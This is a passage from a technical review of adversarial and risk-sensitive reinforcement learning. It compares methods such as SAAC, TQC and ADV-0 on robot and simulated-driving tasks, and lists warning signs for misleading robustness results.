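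However, the comparison is not quite fair to CVaR. TQC with CVaR dropped only the best 16% of predicted returns. For a Gaussian, this equals subtracting 0.29 standard deviations from the mean, while SAAC's adversary used a weight of 1. A more cautious version of TQC might have closed the gap. Flet-Berliac and Basu also estimated the spread from the values of different states and actions in a training batch, which is not the spread of returns from any one action. SAAC's advantage may therefore come more from keeping away from a second policy than from measuring risk. Because the failures occurred during training, the results do not show how the finished robots would behave in new conditions.

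### Cross-tests in long-tail driving

The best recent example of testing against unseen opponents has no risk terms at all. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a simulated car against traffic that tries to lower its expected return. A generator proposes several paths for another vehicle, and the method, ADV-0, favours those that would hurt the car most. In the full version the generator also learns to propose more damaging paths, while staying close to the way people really drive. The researchers trained cars against five kinds of traffic and tested each car in five kinds. The table gives crash rates, averaged over six learning algorithms with five runs each:

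| Trained with | Recorded traffic | ADV-0, fixed generator | CAT | Heuristic attacks | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0, full version | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 21.7% | 26.3% |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 26.1% | 30.7% |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 27.9% | 31.2% |
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 31.0% | 33.9% |

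CAT and SAGE are earlier ways of generating hostile traffic. The SAGE column is the fairest test because none of the cars trained with SAGE. In that column, the crash rate was 33.9% for cars trained on recorded traffic and 26.3% for cars trained with ADV-0. The difference between ADV-0's two versions, 0.7 percentage points, is too small to distinguish from chance. Cars trained with CAT crashed more often against CAT than ADV-0's cars did, so familiarity with the opponent gave them little advantage here.

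A smaller test crossed two versions of the car with two versions of the adversary and measured the average return:

| | Against the fixed generator | Against the learning generator |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained with the fixed generator | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Car trained with the learning generator | 44.6 | 43.5 |

The learning generator is the harder opponent for both cars, and the car that trained with it does better against both opponents. A similar experiment could test the effect of risk by training one protagonist with a risk-neutral adversary and another with a risk-seeking adversary, then testing both against new adversaries of each kind. If the second protagonist did better only against risk-seeking opponents, it would have learned to handle a particular style of attack.

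The researchers also tested the cars on rare dangerous scenes taken from real driving records rather than designed by an adversary. When the surrounding traffic reacted to the car, cars from the full version had near misses in 63% of scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for cars trained on recorded traffic. The paper defines a near miss as coming close without colliding, so a car could lower its near-miss rate by crashing instead, and the rate is useful only alongside a crash rate.

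ADV-0 did worse when it almost always chose the most damaging path than when it left some chance of choosing others, which affects the design of the six arms. Making an adversary risk-seeking may also change its overall strength, so a difference between arms 3 and 5 could come from strength rather than risk. Repeating the comparison at several force limits would help distinguish the two effects.

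### Warning signs

Some patterns in the results should make a reader suspicious even when the headline figure is good:

- The agent crashes less because it barely moves. In *DiffCVaR* (2026), a robot had to cross a space with more obstacles than in training. The risk-aware method cut collisions from 57.6% to 7.8%, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the average trip took 16 seconds instead of 6, and 4% of trips ran out of time. It still reached the goal in 88% of trials, so the gain is real, but it came at a price that a collision rate alone would hide.
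- Episodes end too early. A short time limit flatters an agent that gets stuck. Patterson and colleagues found that cutting episodes at 200 steps on one standard task made an algorithm look much better and less variable than a limit of 10,000 did.
- A competing method cannot do the task under normal conditions. In Foffano and colleagues' experiments, the method trained against worst-case physics scored 362 on the undisturbed hopper, where ordinary PPO scored 2,999. Beating it under changed physics says little about worst-case training in general.
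- A new adversary does no more damage than random noise. To check that the adversary has not simply failed to learn, an experimenter can test the same adversary method on a policy that is known to be fragile.
- The critic's CVaR is much higher than the CVaR measured in test episodes. The critic has then missed part of the lower tail, and the protagonist was not guarding against the risk that its objective describes.
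- The policy loses a smaller share of its return but still ends up lower. A robot that drops from 50 to 45 under disturbance looks steadier than one that drops from 100 to 60, but the second is better in both conditions.
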